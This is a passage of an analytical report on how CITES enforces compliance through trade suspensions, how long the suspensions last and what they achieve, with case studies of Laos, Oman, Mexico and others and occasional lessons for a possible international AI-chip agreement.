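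In 2018, the Committee had already given Comoros 60 days to avoid a suspension. Its new draft reached Geneva on 30 January 2024, twenty days after the suspensions of Oman, Dominica and Libya had taken effect. The Secretariat maintains that it judged all countries by the same criteria. Unlike Oman, Comoros submitted a text that lawyers could analyse, but that does not explain why it got extra time.

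Mongolia has gone furthest in using progress reports to avoid suspension. The Committee agreed to a suspension in March 2022, but Mongolia stopped it from taking effect by submitting evidence of progress. The Secretariat recommended another for the November 2023 meeting, then dropped the proposal when Mongolia sent an update shortly before the meeting. Mongolia received a full legal analysis in January 2024 and did not respond further. The Secretariat told the Committee that Mongolia seemed to have submitted its reports only to avoid suspension, and in February 2025 it again recommended suspending trade with Mongolia, along with Comoros and Lebanon.

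The number of Parties with no progress to report fell from 46 before the November 2023 meeting to 18 a year later, but only five countries moved into Category 1 over that year. The two counts cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but warnings seem to get governments to report progress sooner than they get them to pass laws. Mongolia gained almost three years by sending two updates. Such delays are tolerable for wildlife legislation, which many governments neglect for lack of staff. Under an AI agreement, a government could use the same leniency to finish a forbidden training run while its parliament considered a bill.

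### Missing annual reports

Each Party must submit its annual trade report by 31 October. The Secretariat can extend the deadline if the Party asks in writing beforehand and gives an adequate justification. In the 2013 version of Resolution Conf. 11.17, CITES instructs the Standing Committee to determine which Parties have failed to provide their reports within the deadline "for three consecutive years and without having provided adequate justification". CITES recommends that Parties not authorise any trade in listed species with those the Committee identifies.

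In practice the Committee looks for reports that are still missing, although the rule's wording would also cover a Party that sent three reports in a row a few weeks late. In February 2025 the Committee again left the Secretariat to apply the three-year test, this time to the Bahamas, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Malawi, Mali and Samoa. Any suspension would last until the country provided the missing reports.

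A suspension for missing reports is wider than one for a missing law, because it also covers non-commercial trade, such as exchanges between museums or zoos. Liberia, already under a commercial suspension over its legislation, would lose most of its remaining CITES trade. The argument for the stricter penalty, which seems harsh for a missing table of figures, is that a country can end the suspension by sending the table, without a vote in parliament.

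Some governments still do not submit their annual reports. Grenada had submitted none since 2013 and was still under suspension when Secretariat staff visited in March 2024. Its trade in queen conch, a large edible sea snail, was under a separate suspension. A small administration may see little reason to compile years of old records if its main export would stay blocked anyway.

The strict rule applies only to the annual trade report. Parties also owe a report every two years on their laws and enforcement. According to a table of reporting duties that CITES compiled after its 2016 conference, nobody had yet taken compliance measures over this second report. It is the one that covers whether officials enforce the treaty, though a government that enforces badly is unlikely to report on this reliably.

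The test also does not cover whether the reported figures are true. Under CITES, others can partly make up for this by comparing them with the importing country's figures. Members of an AI agreement could similarly check a declared stock of imported chips against supplier states' records, but they could not check a declaration about domestic training runs this way.

### Weak enforcement under Article XIII

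The Secretariat has to show, case by case, that a government's measures against illegal trade are inadequate. It relies on inspection missions, seizures, permit records and information from other Parties. A briefing by Geneva Environment Network (2023) for that year's Standing Committee meeting lists five cases that arose from such missions:

- Bangladesh, over illegal trade in live birds and shark products;
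- Cameroon, over its management of and trade in the hardwood *Pericopsis elata*;
- China, over commercial trade in live Asian elephants;
- Ecuador, over trade in shark products;
- the European Union, over animals bred in captivity.

Cameroon, China and the European Union were all in Category 1 at the end of 2024, meaning that their laws met the four requirements, but the Secretariat still found reasons to investigate how they applied those laws. A Category 1 rating is therefore weak evidence of good enforcement, so CITES needs a separate way to deal with parties that have adequate laws but may not enforce them.

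This route has no fixed timetable or scope. The Committee writes recommendations for each country, sets a date for a progress report and decides at the next meeting whether the country has done enough. It can limit a suspension to one species or extend it to all commercial trade, as it threatened to do with Laos in 2022. The conditions for lifting a suspension vary by case.

The Cameroonian timber case, which began with tips in June 2021, ended in February 2025. The Committee congratulated Cameroon and found no remaining compliance matters with its trade in listed tree species. It still encouraged Cameroon to submit its annual report on illegal trade, add foreign timber to its tracking system, and keep Cameroonian logs apart from those of neighbouring countries at its ports. Some of these gaps concern the origin of the wood, which permits are supposed to guarantee.

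On the same afternoon, the Committee maintained a suspension of Cameroon's commercial trade in another listed tree, *Pterocarpus erinaceus*, or West African rosewood. The two decisions are consistent only if the clearance excludes the rosewood case, which its wording does not do. Parties had dealt with rosewood separately, in an accelerated Article XIII procedure covering all the countries where the tree grows.

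That procedure shows how the Standing Committee can make judgements about enforcement more measurable. To resume exports, a country must prove that its timber was legally sourced (a "legal acquisition finding") and that the harvest is sustainable. The Plants Committee, one of CITES's two scientific committees, accepted a quota of about 55,385 cubic metres for Mali. By February 2025, Mali had proved legal origin for about 39,950 cubic metres, and the Standing Committee had lifted the suspension for that volume while keeping it for the remaining 15,434. Mali could therefore resume exports in stages as it supplied evidence, whereas Oman had to meet all its requirements first.

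Such a condition still depends on documents from the exporting government, which sellers of illegal timber have good reason to forge. But it is harder to meet than a request for progress, because it covers a specific quantity of wood and both the Secretariat and the Committee's chair must accept the evidence.

### National Ivory Action Plans

For elephant ivory, the Parties have tried to replace a general judgement about enforcement with a list of tasks. The Committee asks a country that plays a significant part in the illegal trade to write a National Ivory Action Plan, with deadlines on matters such as legislation, prosecution, border checks and public awareness. The government reports on its progress, the Secretariat assesses the reports, and the Committee decides whether the country has done enough to leave the process, must continue, or should face compliance measures.

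The choice of countries draws heavily on a database of ivory seizures that TRAFFIC, a wildlife trade monitoring organisation, manages for CITES. Seizure figures are hard to interpret because a port that seizes a lot of ivory may have a serious smuggling problem or unusually diligent inspectors, while one that seizes none may have honest traders or corrupt officials. Analysts adjust for differences in enforcement and reporting, but a government that tightens its inspections can still attract attention because it seizes more ivory.

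Completing a plan does not prove that it worked. A government can train customs officers, hold workshops and amend penalties while smugglers move to another port. When the Committee recommended suspensions over ivory plans in January 2016, governments could end them by submitting a progress report, even though ivory was where the harm was most visible. The process was up for review at the 2025 conference, according to the contents list of a briefing by TRAFFIC (2025).

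### The Review of Significant Trade

A country with sound laws, punctual reports and honest inspectors may still export too many of one animal or plant. The Review of Significant Trade deals with this problem for Appendix II species. Each case concerns one species, or a small group of related species, in one country, and the rest of that country's wildlife trade continues.

The process has five main steps:

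1. After a Conference of the Parties, the Animals Committee or the Plants Committee selects cases for review. It can add an urgent one outside the usual schedule, as the Plants Committee did with West African rosewood in 2021.
2. The Secretariat consults the countries concerned and the scientific committee classifies the cases. Those in the category "action is needed" go on to the next stage.
3. The scientific committee recommends remedies, such as a population survey or an export quota.
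4. If the country does not carry them out, the Standing Committee may recommend that Parties suspend trade in that species with it.
5. The Committee lifts the suspension when the country shows that its exports meet the treaty's sustainability rules. It must also review suspensions that have lasted more than two years.

The scientific test is seldom simple to meet, since a sound quota may require field surveys that a poor country cannot pay for. Several governments told the Secretariat that donors prefer large, popular animals to obscure ones, and Madagascar complained that it had received no help to build the necessary capacity. The Secretariat also admitted that the scientific committees' recommendations had been inconsistent, according to CITES's *Review of recommendations to suspend trade made more than two years ago* (2018). The Parties have since adopted principles under which recommendations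 should be feasible and measurable and should have deadlines.

Some suspensions ended because better scientific information became available. In February 2025 the Committee lifted a 2013 suspension of trade in emperor scorpions from Togo, on condition that Togo publish an annual quota of 20,000 live specimens and limit their size. Mozambique had been suspended from trading cycads, which are palm-like plants, since 2006. The Committee narrowed that suspension to a single species and withdrew it in 2022, after a report concluded that the species did not grow naturally in Mozambique, according to CITES's *Overview of the Review of Significant Trade* (2023).

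A country can also leave the review by setting its export quota at zero. In 2018 Laos told the Secretariat that it did not intend to resume exports of six kinds of reptile, including pythons and cobras, and the Secretariat suggested that a zero quota could replace the suspensions. This option makes sense for a government that has given up the trade, but the Secretariat found that some countries had set zero quotas to avoid the recommended work and later resumed exporting the same species.

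Such exports can be legitimate if the population has recovered. The rules require the country to justify any change in the quota to the Secretariat and the chair of the scientific committee, and to get their agreement. A voluntary quota is weaker than a suspension, which alerts every importing country, because it puts more of the responsibility on an exporter that was already in trouble. The Secretariat thought the practice worth investigating further.

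The routes differ in how much they leave to judgement and in how much a government can achieve by sending documents:

| Route | Scope of a suspension | How objective the test is | How easily a state can satisfy it on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing laws | Commercial trade in all listed species | Fairly objective: four published requirements, but "significant and substantive steps" needs judgement | Easily before the suspension takes effect, with a draft and a timetable; afterwards only with a law in force |
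| Missing annual reports | All trade in all listed species | Very objective: three consecutive years, with an exception for adequate justification | Very easily, by sending the reports; the test does not cover their accuracy |
| Weak enforcement (Article XIII) | From one species to all commercial trade | Least objective: the Committee weighs missions, seizures and progress | With difficulty, although progress reports can postpone a decision |
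| National Ivory Action Plans | Commercial trade, in the 2016 cases | Partly objective: the tasks are listed, but their effect on smuggling is hard to measure | Fairly easily, since a progress report was the condition for release in 2016 |
| Review of Significant Trade | One species, or a few, from one country | Partly objective: a scientific test that often lacks data | Easily with a zero quota, provided the country gives up the exports |

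## How often trade was suspended, for how long, and how suspensions ended

Published totals of CITES suspensions often mix country-wide suspensions with those that cover a single species. They also differ in whether they count states, recommendations, or pairs of a species and a country.

### Totals since 1985

Sand (2013), in *Enforcing CITES*, counted at least 43 states, including some non-members, that had faced trade sanctions under the treaty since 1985, or about three every two years. This count understates how often the Standing Committee acts, because a state can be sanctioned more than once. Dominica, for example, came under a trade suspension in 2018 over missing reports and another in January 2024 over its laws.

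The best-known early suspensions applied to whole countries. They covered Bolivia and the United Arab Emirates in the mid-1980s and Thailand in 1991. Thailand's suspension ended the following year. The Emirates left the treaty in 1988 and rejoined in 1990. Leaving CITES gives a suspended state little relief, because a suspension can also cover countries outside the treaty. An AI agreement would need a similar power, or a state could escape a suspension by withdrawing.

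In January 2018, CITES listed 66 pairs of a species and a country under suspension, all from the Review of Significant Trade and involving 23 countries. In March 2023, Voigt and Scanlon reported 31 recommendations in force, including those for missing reports and missing laws. The two figures probably use different units, so the fall from 66 to 31 does not show that suspensions became rarer. Counting each country once per type of case reduces the 66 pairs to 23, and adding the known suspensions on other grounds gives at least 28 at the end of January 2018. On that basis, the number in force hardly changed in five years.

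Many cases stay under review without a suspension. According to CITES, the Committee considered 14 such animal cases in March 2022 and kept several open, including those of two parrots from Guyana and a box turtle from Indonesia. A count of suspensions therefore leaves out governments that were under pressure but never lost any trade.

### Suspensions with known dates

The record is fuller for the period between the 2016 and 2019 conferences. In *Report of the Chair*, Caceres (2019) lists thirteen suspensions that the Standing Committee, which she chaired, imposed or withdrew in that time. Seven of them began in this period. She counts six withdrawals, but eight entries have a withdrawal date. She probably counted only suspensions already in force in 2016, leaving out Dominica and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, whose suspensions began and ended between the conferences.

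Her entries and the January 2018 list together name 31 countries. With Liberia, under suspension since 2016, at least 32 countries were under some kind of suspension at some point in less than three years. Seven of them lost commercial trade, or all trade, in every listed species. The other 25 appear in these records only for particular species.

The tables below add some later endings to Caceres's entries. Her dates are when the Secretariat informed the Parties, which can be weeks after the Committee's decision. She gives no reasons for the withdrawals, so reasons marked "presumably" are inferred from the rules for that type of case.

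Country-wide suspensions:

| Country | Trigger | Imposed | Lifted | Time in force | Reason for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Missing reports | 30 January 2018 | 8 February 2018 | 9 days | Presumably sent the reports |
| Dominica | Missing reports | 30 January 2018 | 17 May 2018 | 3½ months | Presumably sent the reports |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | Missing reports | 16 March 2016 | 20 January 2017 | 10 months | Presumably sent the reports |
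| Guinea-Bissau | Missing law | 23 March 2016 | 22 January 2018 | 22 months | Presumably brought a law into force |
| Oman | Missing law | 10 January 2024 | 6 May 2026 | Almost 28 months | Completed its legislation |
| Laos | Weak enforcement | 2023 | 4 November 2026 | About 3 years | Made "significant progress" |
| Lesotho | Missing reports | 17 May 2013 | 31 July 2017 | 4 years 2 months | Presumably sent the reports |
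| Djibouti | Missing reports | 30 January 2018 | Still in force in 2019 | Over a year | None |
| Liberia | Missing law | 2016 | Still in force in early 2025 | Over 8 years | None |

Species-level suspensions:

| Country and species | Trigger | Imposed | Lifted | Time in force | Reason for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic, grey parrot | Significant trade | 15 March 2016 | 15 January 2018 | 22 months | Probably the species' move to Appendix I |
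| Mozambique, hippopotamus | Significant trade | 7 September 2012 | 15 January 2018 | 5 years 4 months | Unknown |
| Equatorial Guinea, grey parrot | Significant trade | 22 August 2008 | 15 January 2018 | 9 years 5 months | Probably the species' move to Appendix I |
| Togo, emperor scorpion | Significant trade | 2 May 2013 | February 2025 | Almost 12 years | Better data, with a quota and a size limit |
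| Mozambique, cycads | Significant trade | 6 December 2006 | 2022 | About 15 years | The last species covered did not grow there |
| Laos, Siamese rosewood | Article XIII | 1 February 2017 | Still in force in 2019 | Over 2 years | None |
| Laos, all rosewoods of the genus *Dalbergia* | Article XIII | 1 November 2018 | Still in force in 2019 | Some months | None |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, stockpiled pangolin products | Article XIII | 1 November 2018 | Still in force in 2019 | Some months | None |
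| Nigeria, West African rosewood | Article XIII | 1 November 2018 | Still in force in 2019 | Some months | None |

On 30 January 2018 the Secretariat announced trade suspensions for Djibouti, Dominica, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines over missing annual reports. Saint Vincent's suspension ended after nine days and Dominica's after three and a half months, but Djibouti's was still in force the following year. The same rules applied to all three, so the difference must come from how many records each government had at hand, how many staff it could spare, and how much it cared about the trade. The nine-day suspension suggests that Saint Vincent's reports were nearly ready, and customs officers abroad may hardly have noticed it.

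*International protection of endangered species in the face of wildlife trade* (2017) treats the time that sanctioned states take to return to compliance as one indicator of the success of CITES embargoes. Duration is a fair measure of how quickly a government responded, but a weaker measure of how much the sanction changed, because a table of old export figures is much easier to produce than a wildlife law. Dominica regained its trade within four months in 2018, then lost it again six years later because it still had not passed such a law.

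### Typical durations and the bias from open cases

The eight suspensions in Caceres's list that ended lasted a median of 22 months. The five country-wide suspensions lasted a median of ten months, and the three species-level ones a median of five years and four months. These samples are very small, and counting Oman and Laos in the country-wide group would raise its median from ten months to 22.

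A median of finished suspensions leaves out those still open, which tend to be longer. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard statistical correction, treats an open suspension as having lasted at least as long as it has so far. Applied to all thirteen of Caceres's entries, with the open ones counted up to 23 May 2019, when the conference was due to begin, it still gives a median of about 22 months. Three of the five open suspensions had begun only the previous November, so they reveal little about how long suspensions last.

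The corrected list still has a larger gap. Caceres included only suspensions that started or ended between the two conferences, so a suspension that began in 1995 and continued throughout the period does not appear. The Secretariat's January 2018 list of species-country pairs includes those cases. It has 56 lines, some of which group related species, and the median starting date is 7 September 2012. Half of these suspensions had therefore already lasted more than five years, and none had ended.

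That list has the opposite fault. It shows only the suspensions in force on one day, so it would almost certainly include one that lasted twenty years but would probably miss one that lasted nine days. A typical species-level suspension may therefore be shorter than the list suggests. It is still reasonable to conclude that country-wide suspensions usually last from some months to a few years, and that species-level ones often last for many years.

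These durations matter for an AI agreement that lets members withdraw at short notice. Of the eight suspensions in Caceres's list that ended, only two did so within four months, the notice period that Finke recommends. With that notice period, most of the suspended states would have had time to leave before the others restored their trade. A member that expected a long suspension would have to weigh complying against leaving, and the agreement could influence the choice by continuing to withhold chips from states that left.

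### Suspensions that last for decades

In the January 2018 list, 20 of the 56 entries were more than ten years old. The two oldest, from 20 April 1993, suspended Tanzania's exports of the pancake tortoise and Fischer's lovebird, a small parrot. The tortoise suspension exempted animals from ranches and breeding farms, under a quota agreed with the Secretariat. Eight more entries date from 20 January 1995. Six cover a parrot, a chameleon and four geckos from Madagascar, and two cover birdwing butterflies from the Solomon Islands.

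For its 2018 review of these cases, the Secretariat hired the World Conservation Monitoring Centre, a research body that works with the United Nations Environment Programme, to ask governments about 33 of the pairs. The Secretariat wrote to the other governments itself. Only 13 of the 23 countries had replied by the time it wrote its report. Benin answered that it could not meet the deadline. Guinea had no export data for its seahorses because it had issued no permits since 2013. In most of the 33 cases, the Centre found little or no progress on what the scientific committees had asked for.

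Part of the explanation is that the Committee has carried out its required reviews of old suspensions irregularly, partly because detailed studies cost money. The Secretariat provided comprehensive overviews in 2008 and 2010. In 2012 it had no funds for one, so the Committee looked at only some of the cases, and the next full review came in 2016. A country whose wildlife had recovered in the meantime could still ask for its suspension to be lifted, but it would have had to provide the evidence itself.

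Some governments never answered the Secretariat. Others contacted neighbouring countries, regional representatives or individual experts instead, which the Secretariat thought might sometimes reflect a language problem. Several could not find a specialist to survey the species. A ministry also has little reason to do this work for a species, such as a gecko, whose trade brings in only a few thousand dollars a year.

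Whether a long suspension counts as a failure depends on its purpose. A country-wide suspension over a missing law is meant to get the law passed, so Liberia's long suspension shows that the pressure was too weak. A species-level suspension also protects the species directly, as long as importing countries enforce it. Tanzania's lovebirds may have been safer from the pet trade after 25 years of suspension than they would have been under a doubtful quota. Suspending trade in AI chips would both press a government to return to compliance and, in the meantime, slow the computing that the agreement was meant to limit. The suspension could therefore be worth keeping even if the government was never going to comply.

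The number of old cases has fallen. The 2018 tables list six plant entries, and by March 2022 four plant suspensions more than two years old remained in the review, according to CITES. In November 2022 the Committee removed two other plant cases, one from Nepal and one from Paraguay, and kept a third, from India.

### Compliance, progress and other endings

The tables suggest that the type of case largely determines whether a suspension ends with full compliance or only with sufficient progress. Six of the seven country-wide suspensions that ended were for missing reports or missing laws. A government normally has to supply these before trade can resume, so those six probably ended in full compliance with the duty to report or legislate. Even so, the governments may not have been complying with the rest of the treaty.

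Laos is the only country in the tables whose suspension was lifted clearly because of sufficient progress. The Committee lifted it on 4 November 2026, citing "significant progress" against trafficking networks and in the regulation of bear and tiger farms, and will keep monitoring the country, according to UA.News' *CITES lifts trade sanctions against Laos* (2026). In February 2025 the Committee had refused to lift Oman's suspension when only its regulations were outstanding. The cases differ because Oman had a single step left that anyone could verify. No such step shows that a government has dealt with its smugglers, so the Committee would have to judge progress or keep the suspension indefinitely.

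Species-level suspensions can also end without the government doing what the scientific committee had asked. In the 2018 review, the World Conservation Monitoring Centre recommended ending nine of the 33 it examined, on one of three grounds:

- the Centre expected no trade, because the species no longer seemed to occur in the country or the government had decided to stop exporting wild specimens;
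- the government had proposed a cautious quota that the Centre considered harmless;
- the suspension covered a whole group of species, of which only one was actually found in the country.

All three grounds concern the risk to the species. Only the quota resembles the remedies that the scientific committees usually request, and a government might propose a quota without doing the surveys needed to set it.

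The two grey parrot suspensions probably ended for a reason outside the exporting countries' control. At the 2016 conference the Parties moved the African grey parrot to Appendix I, which took it out of the Review of Significant Trade. On 15 January 2018 the Secretariat told the Parties that the suspensions for the Central African Republic and Equatorial Guinea were over. The birds no longer had any legal market, so counting these two withdrawals as successes for the compliance procedure would be a mistake. These two and the withdrawal for Mozambique's cycads are three of the five species-level endings in the table.

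None of the four Article XIII suspensions of particular species that began between the 2016 and 2019 conferences had ended by the time of Caceres's report. They were recent, but all four also concerned smuggled or doubtful goods (rosewood from Laos and Nigeria, and pangolin stocks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo), and a government cannot resolve such a case simply by sending a document. Part of Mali's rosewood was later released in proportion to the timber whose legal origin Mali had proved, and other suspensions of this kind could be ended in measurable steps in the same way.

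### The meeting of November 2026

The Standing Committee met in Geneva from 2 to 6 November 2026. More than 640 people took part (ATC News, *CITES strengthens wildlife trade controls, anti-trafficking measures at Geneva meeting*, 2026), compared with the previous record of 564, set in 2017. The compliance items included Article XIII cases, captive-bred animals and the National Ivory Action Plans (Geneva Environment Network, *81st Meeting of the CITES Standing Committee*, 2026).

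The Committee released Laos but kept open the case of Mexico, which has promised to protect the vaquita, a nearly extinct porpoise. The Secretariat accepted that Mexico had met 92 of the 101 targets in its action plan, according to La Razón's *México mantiene pendientes nueve metas para proteger a la vaquita marina* (2026). Mexico asked the Committee to accept the other nine as well, and the Committee declined. But it removed from the draft decision an instruction to decide on further compliance measures at its next meeting, as Excélsior's *Batean a México por no proteger a la vaquita marina* reports. Mexico must send another update 90 days before the 2027 meeting. It missed its deadline without losing any trade, and the explicit threat of further measures weakened.

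The Committee also had Cambodia's monkey exports on its agenda. In October the Secretariat had reported that it could neither confirm nor rule out fraud or corruption in that trade (Flynn 2026, *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade*). It had also found little progress on the recommendations it gave Cambodia a year earlier.

In 2018, Ghana was still under trade suspensions that began in 2014 for emperor scorpions and in 2016 for two species of chameleon. ABC Color's *CITES revisará el comercio de varias especies amenazadas, incluidos tiburones y anguilas* (2026) reports that in July 2026, twelve years after the scorpion suspension began, the Animals Committee advised the Standing Committee not to recommend suspending trade in Ghana's chameleons and emperor scorpions. Ghana had submitted scientific assessments before the committee gave this advice.

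## What the suspensions achieved

A suspension can have three kinds of effect. The government at fault may pass the missing law or send the missing reports. Recorded trade in its wildlife may fall. Smuggling may slow enough for the species to recover, which is the purpose of the treaty. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a government can pass laws that satisfy the Committee while smuggling continues unchanged.

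### Laws and reports

Scanlon wrote in early 2024 that the compliance process had advanced the treaty's implementation "much faster than would otherwise have been the case". He also said the process was applied inconsistently and acknowledged that many Parties still fell short. He gave no figures, but the National Legislation Project's grades allow a rough test of his claim.

*A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES*, a 2025 review, reports that 60% of Parties were in Category 1 in 2023, about 9% more than twenty years earlier. If that means percentage points, the share was about 51% in the early 2000s and had hardly changed by 2010, when about half of the Parties still lacked adequate laws. It then rose by about ten points by 2023 and reached 63% at the end of 2024.

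The timing fits Scanlon's claim loosely. The Committee recommended suspending trade with Guinea-Bissau and Liberia over their laws in 2016, drew up its list of priority Parties in 2017, threatened Comoros and Ecuador with suspension in 2018, and recommended at least six more suspensions in November 2023. Five countries moved into Category 1 over the following year. The average over the previous two decades was lower. Only 146 of today's 185 Parties had joined before 2000, according to *Endangered and Exported*, an early draft of Beacham's study of American wildlife imports. If about half of those were in Category 1 at the time, the total rose from about 73 to 111 by 2023, or by fewer than two a year.

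These figures cannot separate the effect of threats from the effect of help, which often went to the same countries, as in Oman's case. One could instead compare the annual trade reports, which countries can be penalised for not submitting, with the two-yearly reports on laws and enforcement, which in practice have carried no such penalty. If Scanlon is right, Parties should submit the annual reports much more reliably. He does not make this comparison. Annual reporting does appears fairly reliable, since the Committee had only nine overdue countries to consider in 2018 and six in February 2025, apart from those already under suspension.

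The Secretariat's grades may be too high. *A theory of change* cites Wyatt (2021), who read the laws of 183 states and the European Union and found that 77 did not prohibit violations of the treaty and another 45 prohibited them only partly. At most 62, about a third, therefore had a full prohibition, which is one of the four requirements for Category 1. The Secretariat and Wyatt must have read some of the same laws differently.

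A suspension also does not guarantee that a country will pass the required law. Djibouti and Liberia had both faced trade suspensions over their legislation, and neither met the requirements in late 2023.

### Threats that left no suspension

A count of suspensions misses the threats that worked, because a government that complies in time is never suspended. In early 2015 the Secretariat warned several governments that had not produced a National Ivory Action Plan. Congo and Angola complied in time, according to *For nations lax about ivory smuggling an easy pass*, published by the conservation charity Save the Elephants. On 19 March the Secretariat asked all Parties to suspend commercial trade with the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Laos and Nigeria. The DRC submitted a plan 18 days later and Laos on 4 September, and the Secretariat ended both suspensions with immediate effect.

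Two later rounds of threats, both over missing laws, had similar results. Caceres's list of suspensions up to 2019 includes neither Comoros nor Ecuador, so both presumably satisfied the Secretariat within the 60 days they were given.

| Round | Avoided suspension | Lost their trade | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivory plans, early 2015 | Angola, Congo | DRC, Laos, Nigeria | The DRC and Laos filed plans within six months |
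| Wildlife laws, October 2018 | Comoros, Ecuador | None | Comoros still lacked an adequate law in early 2025 |
| Wildlife laws, November 2023 | Comoros, Congo, Sierra Leone | Dominica, Libya, Oman | Sierra Leone reached Category 1 by the end of 2024, and Oman in 2026 |

Seven of these thirteen threats ended without a suspension, but the last column shows that Comoros twice avoided suspension without passing a law. Reeve, a specialist on CITES compliance whom Beacham cites, judged in 2006 that suspensions rarely take full effect and almost always spur the offending government into action. The many suspensions in force between the 2016 and 2019 conferences contradict the first claim. The second is still plausible if sending a draft law counts as action.

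In Thailand, the threat of sanctions may have changed more than paperwork. The government began a crackdown on illegal ivory in 2014, and CITES later removed Thailand from its list of eight countries with an illegal ivory trade. According to VietnamPlus' *Thailand removed from CITES' ivory watch list*, the prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, said that Thailand no longer risked sanctions, which would have affected its trade in more than 35,000 species. He evidently had the sanctions in mind, though the government may also have had other reasons for the crackdown.

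Counting only suspensions probably makes the sanction look weaker than it is. Governments that value their wildlife trade, or have a bill nearly ready, tend to comply after a warning. Those that are suspended more often have little trade to lose or too few staff to respond. But some governments that acted after a warning would have acted anyway, so counting them all as successes overstates the threat's effect. Members of an AI agreement would need to record each warning and the response to it, or they would have the same trouble judging whether their sanction worked.

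### Recorded trade, smuggling and wildlife numbers

If importing countries enforce a suspension, recorded trade falls to almost nothing because their officers stop accepting the permits. The trade figures therefore show whether importers are cooperating, but not how many animals leave the forest. A smuggled parrot enters the records only if an officer seizes it. A trader can also obtain permits in another country, and the parrot is then recorded as a lawful export from there.

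Researchers also cannot use CITES's own trade database to compare trade before and after a species is listed, because parties start recording trade in it only after the listing. Beacham, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, avoids this problem by using US import records, which officials collect independently of CITES. His sample has more than three million records from 2000 to 2022 and covers over 20,000 species.

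Beacham uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in imports of a species after its listing with the change over the same period for species that the Parties did not list. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference is the effect of the listing. He finds that listing reduced imports, most of all for popular species. He also looks at wars, in which armed groups may sell wildlife to pay for fighting. Conflict inside a species' range increased exports of unlisted species, and listing cancelled the increase. His initial results suggest that some of the lost legal trade moved to the illegal market.

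The assumption of a common trend is open to doubt. Parties often propose a listing because trade in a species is surging, and the surge may fade on its own. Importers may also stock up in the 90 days before a listing takes effect, which would make the later fall look bigger. Beacham acknowledges that listed species differ systematically from unlisted species.

His study also tests listings rather than suspensions. A listing applies to a species from every Party, whereas a suspension stops trade with one country, and buyers can usually get the same species elsewhere. A suspension should therefore shift more trade to other countries and have a smaller effect on total trade.

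Benedikt Heid and Laura Márquez-Ramos (2023) studied animal populations in an econometric paper on CITES and imperfect enforcement. They conclude that the treaty has been effective for vertebrates and that populations of listed species have grown over time. *A theory of change* does not dispute the growth, but objects that they credit all of it to CITES when other conservation measures may have contributed. The objection is reasonable, because a government that supports a listing may also fund rangers or protect habitat. Heid and Márquez-Ramos's study, too, is about listing, and it cannot establish what happens to a species when the Committee suspends one country's trade.

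A smaller study by Booth and colleagues (2020) examined manta rays in Indonesia using process tracing, which tests whether each step in a chain of events caused the next. It reported some positive results from regulation, including CITES. *A theory of change* finds few other cases in which the treaty has demonstrably protected a species from overexploitation for long. It concludes that CITES is failing to deter illegal or unsustainable trade in many listed species, and attributes this to poor implementation and the treaty's reliance on law enforcement by states.

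### Laos

Laos has faced more kinds of CITES pressure than almost any other country. The treaty took effect there in May 2004. According to CITES's *Application of Article XIII in the Lao People's Democratic Republic* (2016), the country was in several compliance processes at once by 2016, including the Review of Significant Trade and the National Legislation Project. The suspension over its missing ivory plan came in 2015, the same year Thai officers intercepted three huge shipments of illegal ivory bound for Laos.

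In 2016 Laos announced that it would phase out its tiger farms, all of which had links to illegal trade, according to *Tiger trade in Laos and call for trade suspensions at CITES SC71* by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning group. Two years later the government instead allowed them to become safaris and zoos. The number of farms grew, and existing ones expanded.

The suspensions over Laotian rosewood, which began in 2017 and 2018, led to a scientific survey. CITES's *Application of Article XIII in the Lao People's Democratic Republic* (2023), a Secretariat report, describes how the Laotian forestry institute surveyed two rosewood species in eight provinces, found no wild trees in two of the provinces, and concluded that the population was extremely low. Laos had now made the non-detriment finding that the Committee wanted, which showed that almost no trees were left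 to export. It asked for an export quota of zero, and the Secretariat regarded the recommendation as completed. Without an earlier survey, nobody can tell how many of the trees disappeared before the suspensions began.

After the Committee's threat in March 2022, the Lao prime minister signed a decree on wildlife trade on 11 November, the month of the Committee's next meeting. Laos had not regulated this trade before, so the decree was an advance, and the threat probably hastened it. But the decree did not require officials to check that exporters had obtained specimens legally, and it treated "cultural exchange" as non-commercial without defining it. These gaps remained even though the Secretariat and donors had repeatedly pointed them out.

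Enforcement changed less. Laos reported training courses and meetings, including one for 231 senior prosecutors. For January to May 2023 it reported seizures of about 81 kilograms of wildlife, 186 birds and some smaller items, without details of the species or the offenders. It reported no arrests or court cases. The Secretariat wrote that the training did not appear to produce results on the ground and called this a serious concern. The United States, the European Union and several other donors were supporting this work, so even the training may have resulted more from their money than from the threat.

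The Committee recommended the suspension in November 2023. In its notification of 21 November, CITES lists 17 recommendations that Laos had to have "substantially achieved" before trade could resume. Laos had to:

- revise its decree and finish a new wildlife law that would bring it into Category 1;
- investigate and prosecute organised and cross-border smuggling, and report arrests and court results;
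- complete an audit of captive tigers with DNA samples, restrict their breeding and allow no new tiger farms;
- stop exporting live elephants until it could prove that they were captive-bred.

Anyone can check whether a decree exists or an audit is complete, but the word "substantially" let the Committee decide how much was enough. It kept the suspension in February 2025. The following month, CITES announced that Parties could again trade in Laotian plants for which the Secretariat had published an export quota.

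Illegal trade continued in the meantime. *Railroad to extinction* (2025), a report by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, found that neither sanctions nor foreign aid had reduced it "in any meaningful way". It describes state officials profiting from the trade, partly through kickbacks from casinos and tourism. The buyers include Chinese tour groups, whose numbers grew with a new railway from China. A tourist who buys ivory in a Luang Prabang shop and carries it home in a suitcase never applies for a permit, so a suspension of legal exports can prevent the sale only by giving the government a reason to close the shop.

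The evidence on the shops is mixed. In July 2026 the environmental news site Mongabay reported in *Laos's illegal wildlife shops keep growing despite enforcement, investigators find* that the tour schemes seemed to be persisting and even expanding. It said a joint investigation in July 2025 had found up to 21 sites. UA.News puts the number at 35 outlets in two cities, perhaps because it counts shops rather than locations, and reported that by August 2026 most of the original shops had closed and six or seven were still active. Both reports could be accurate if the schemes had moved to new premises. If the closures were real, they came shortly before the Committee's November meeting, which would suggest that its deadline mattered.

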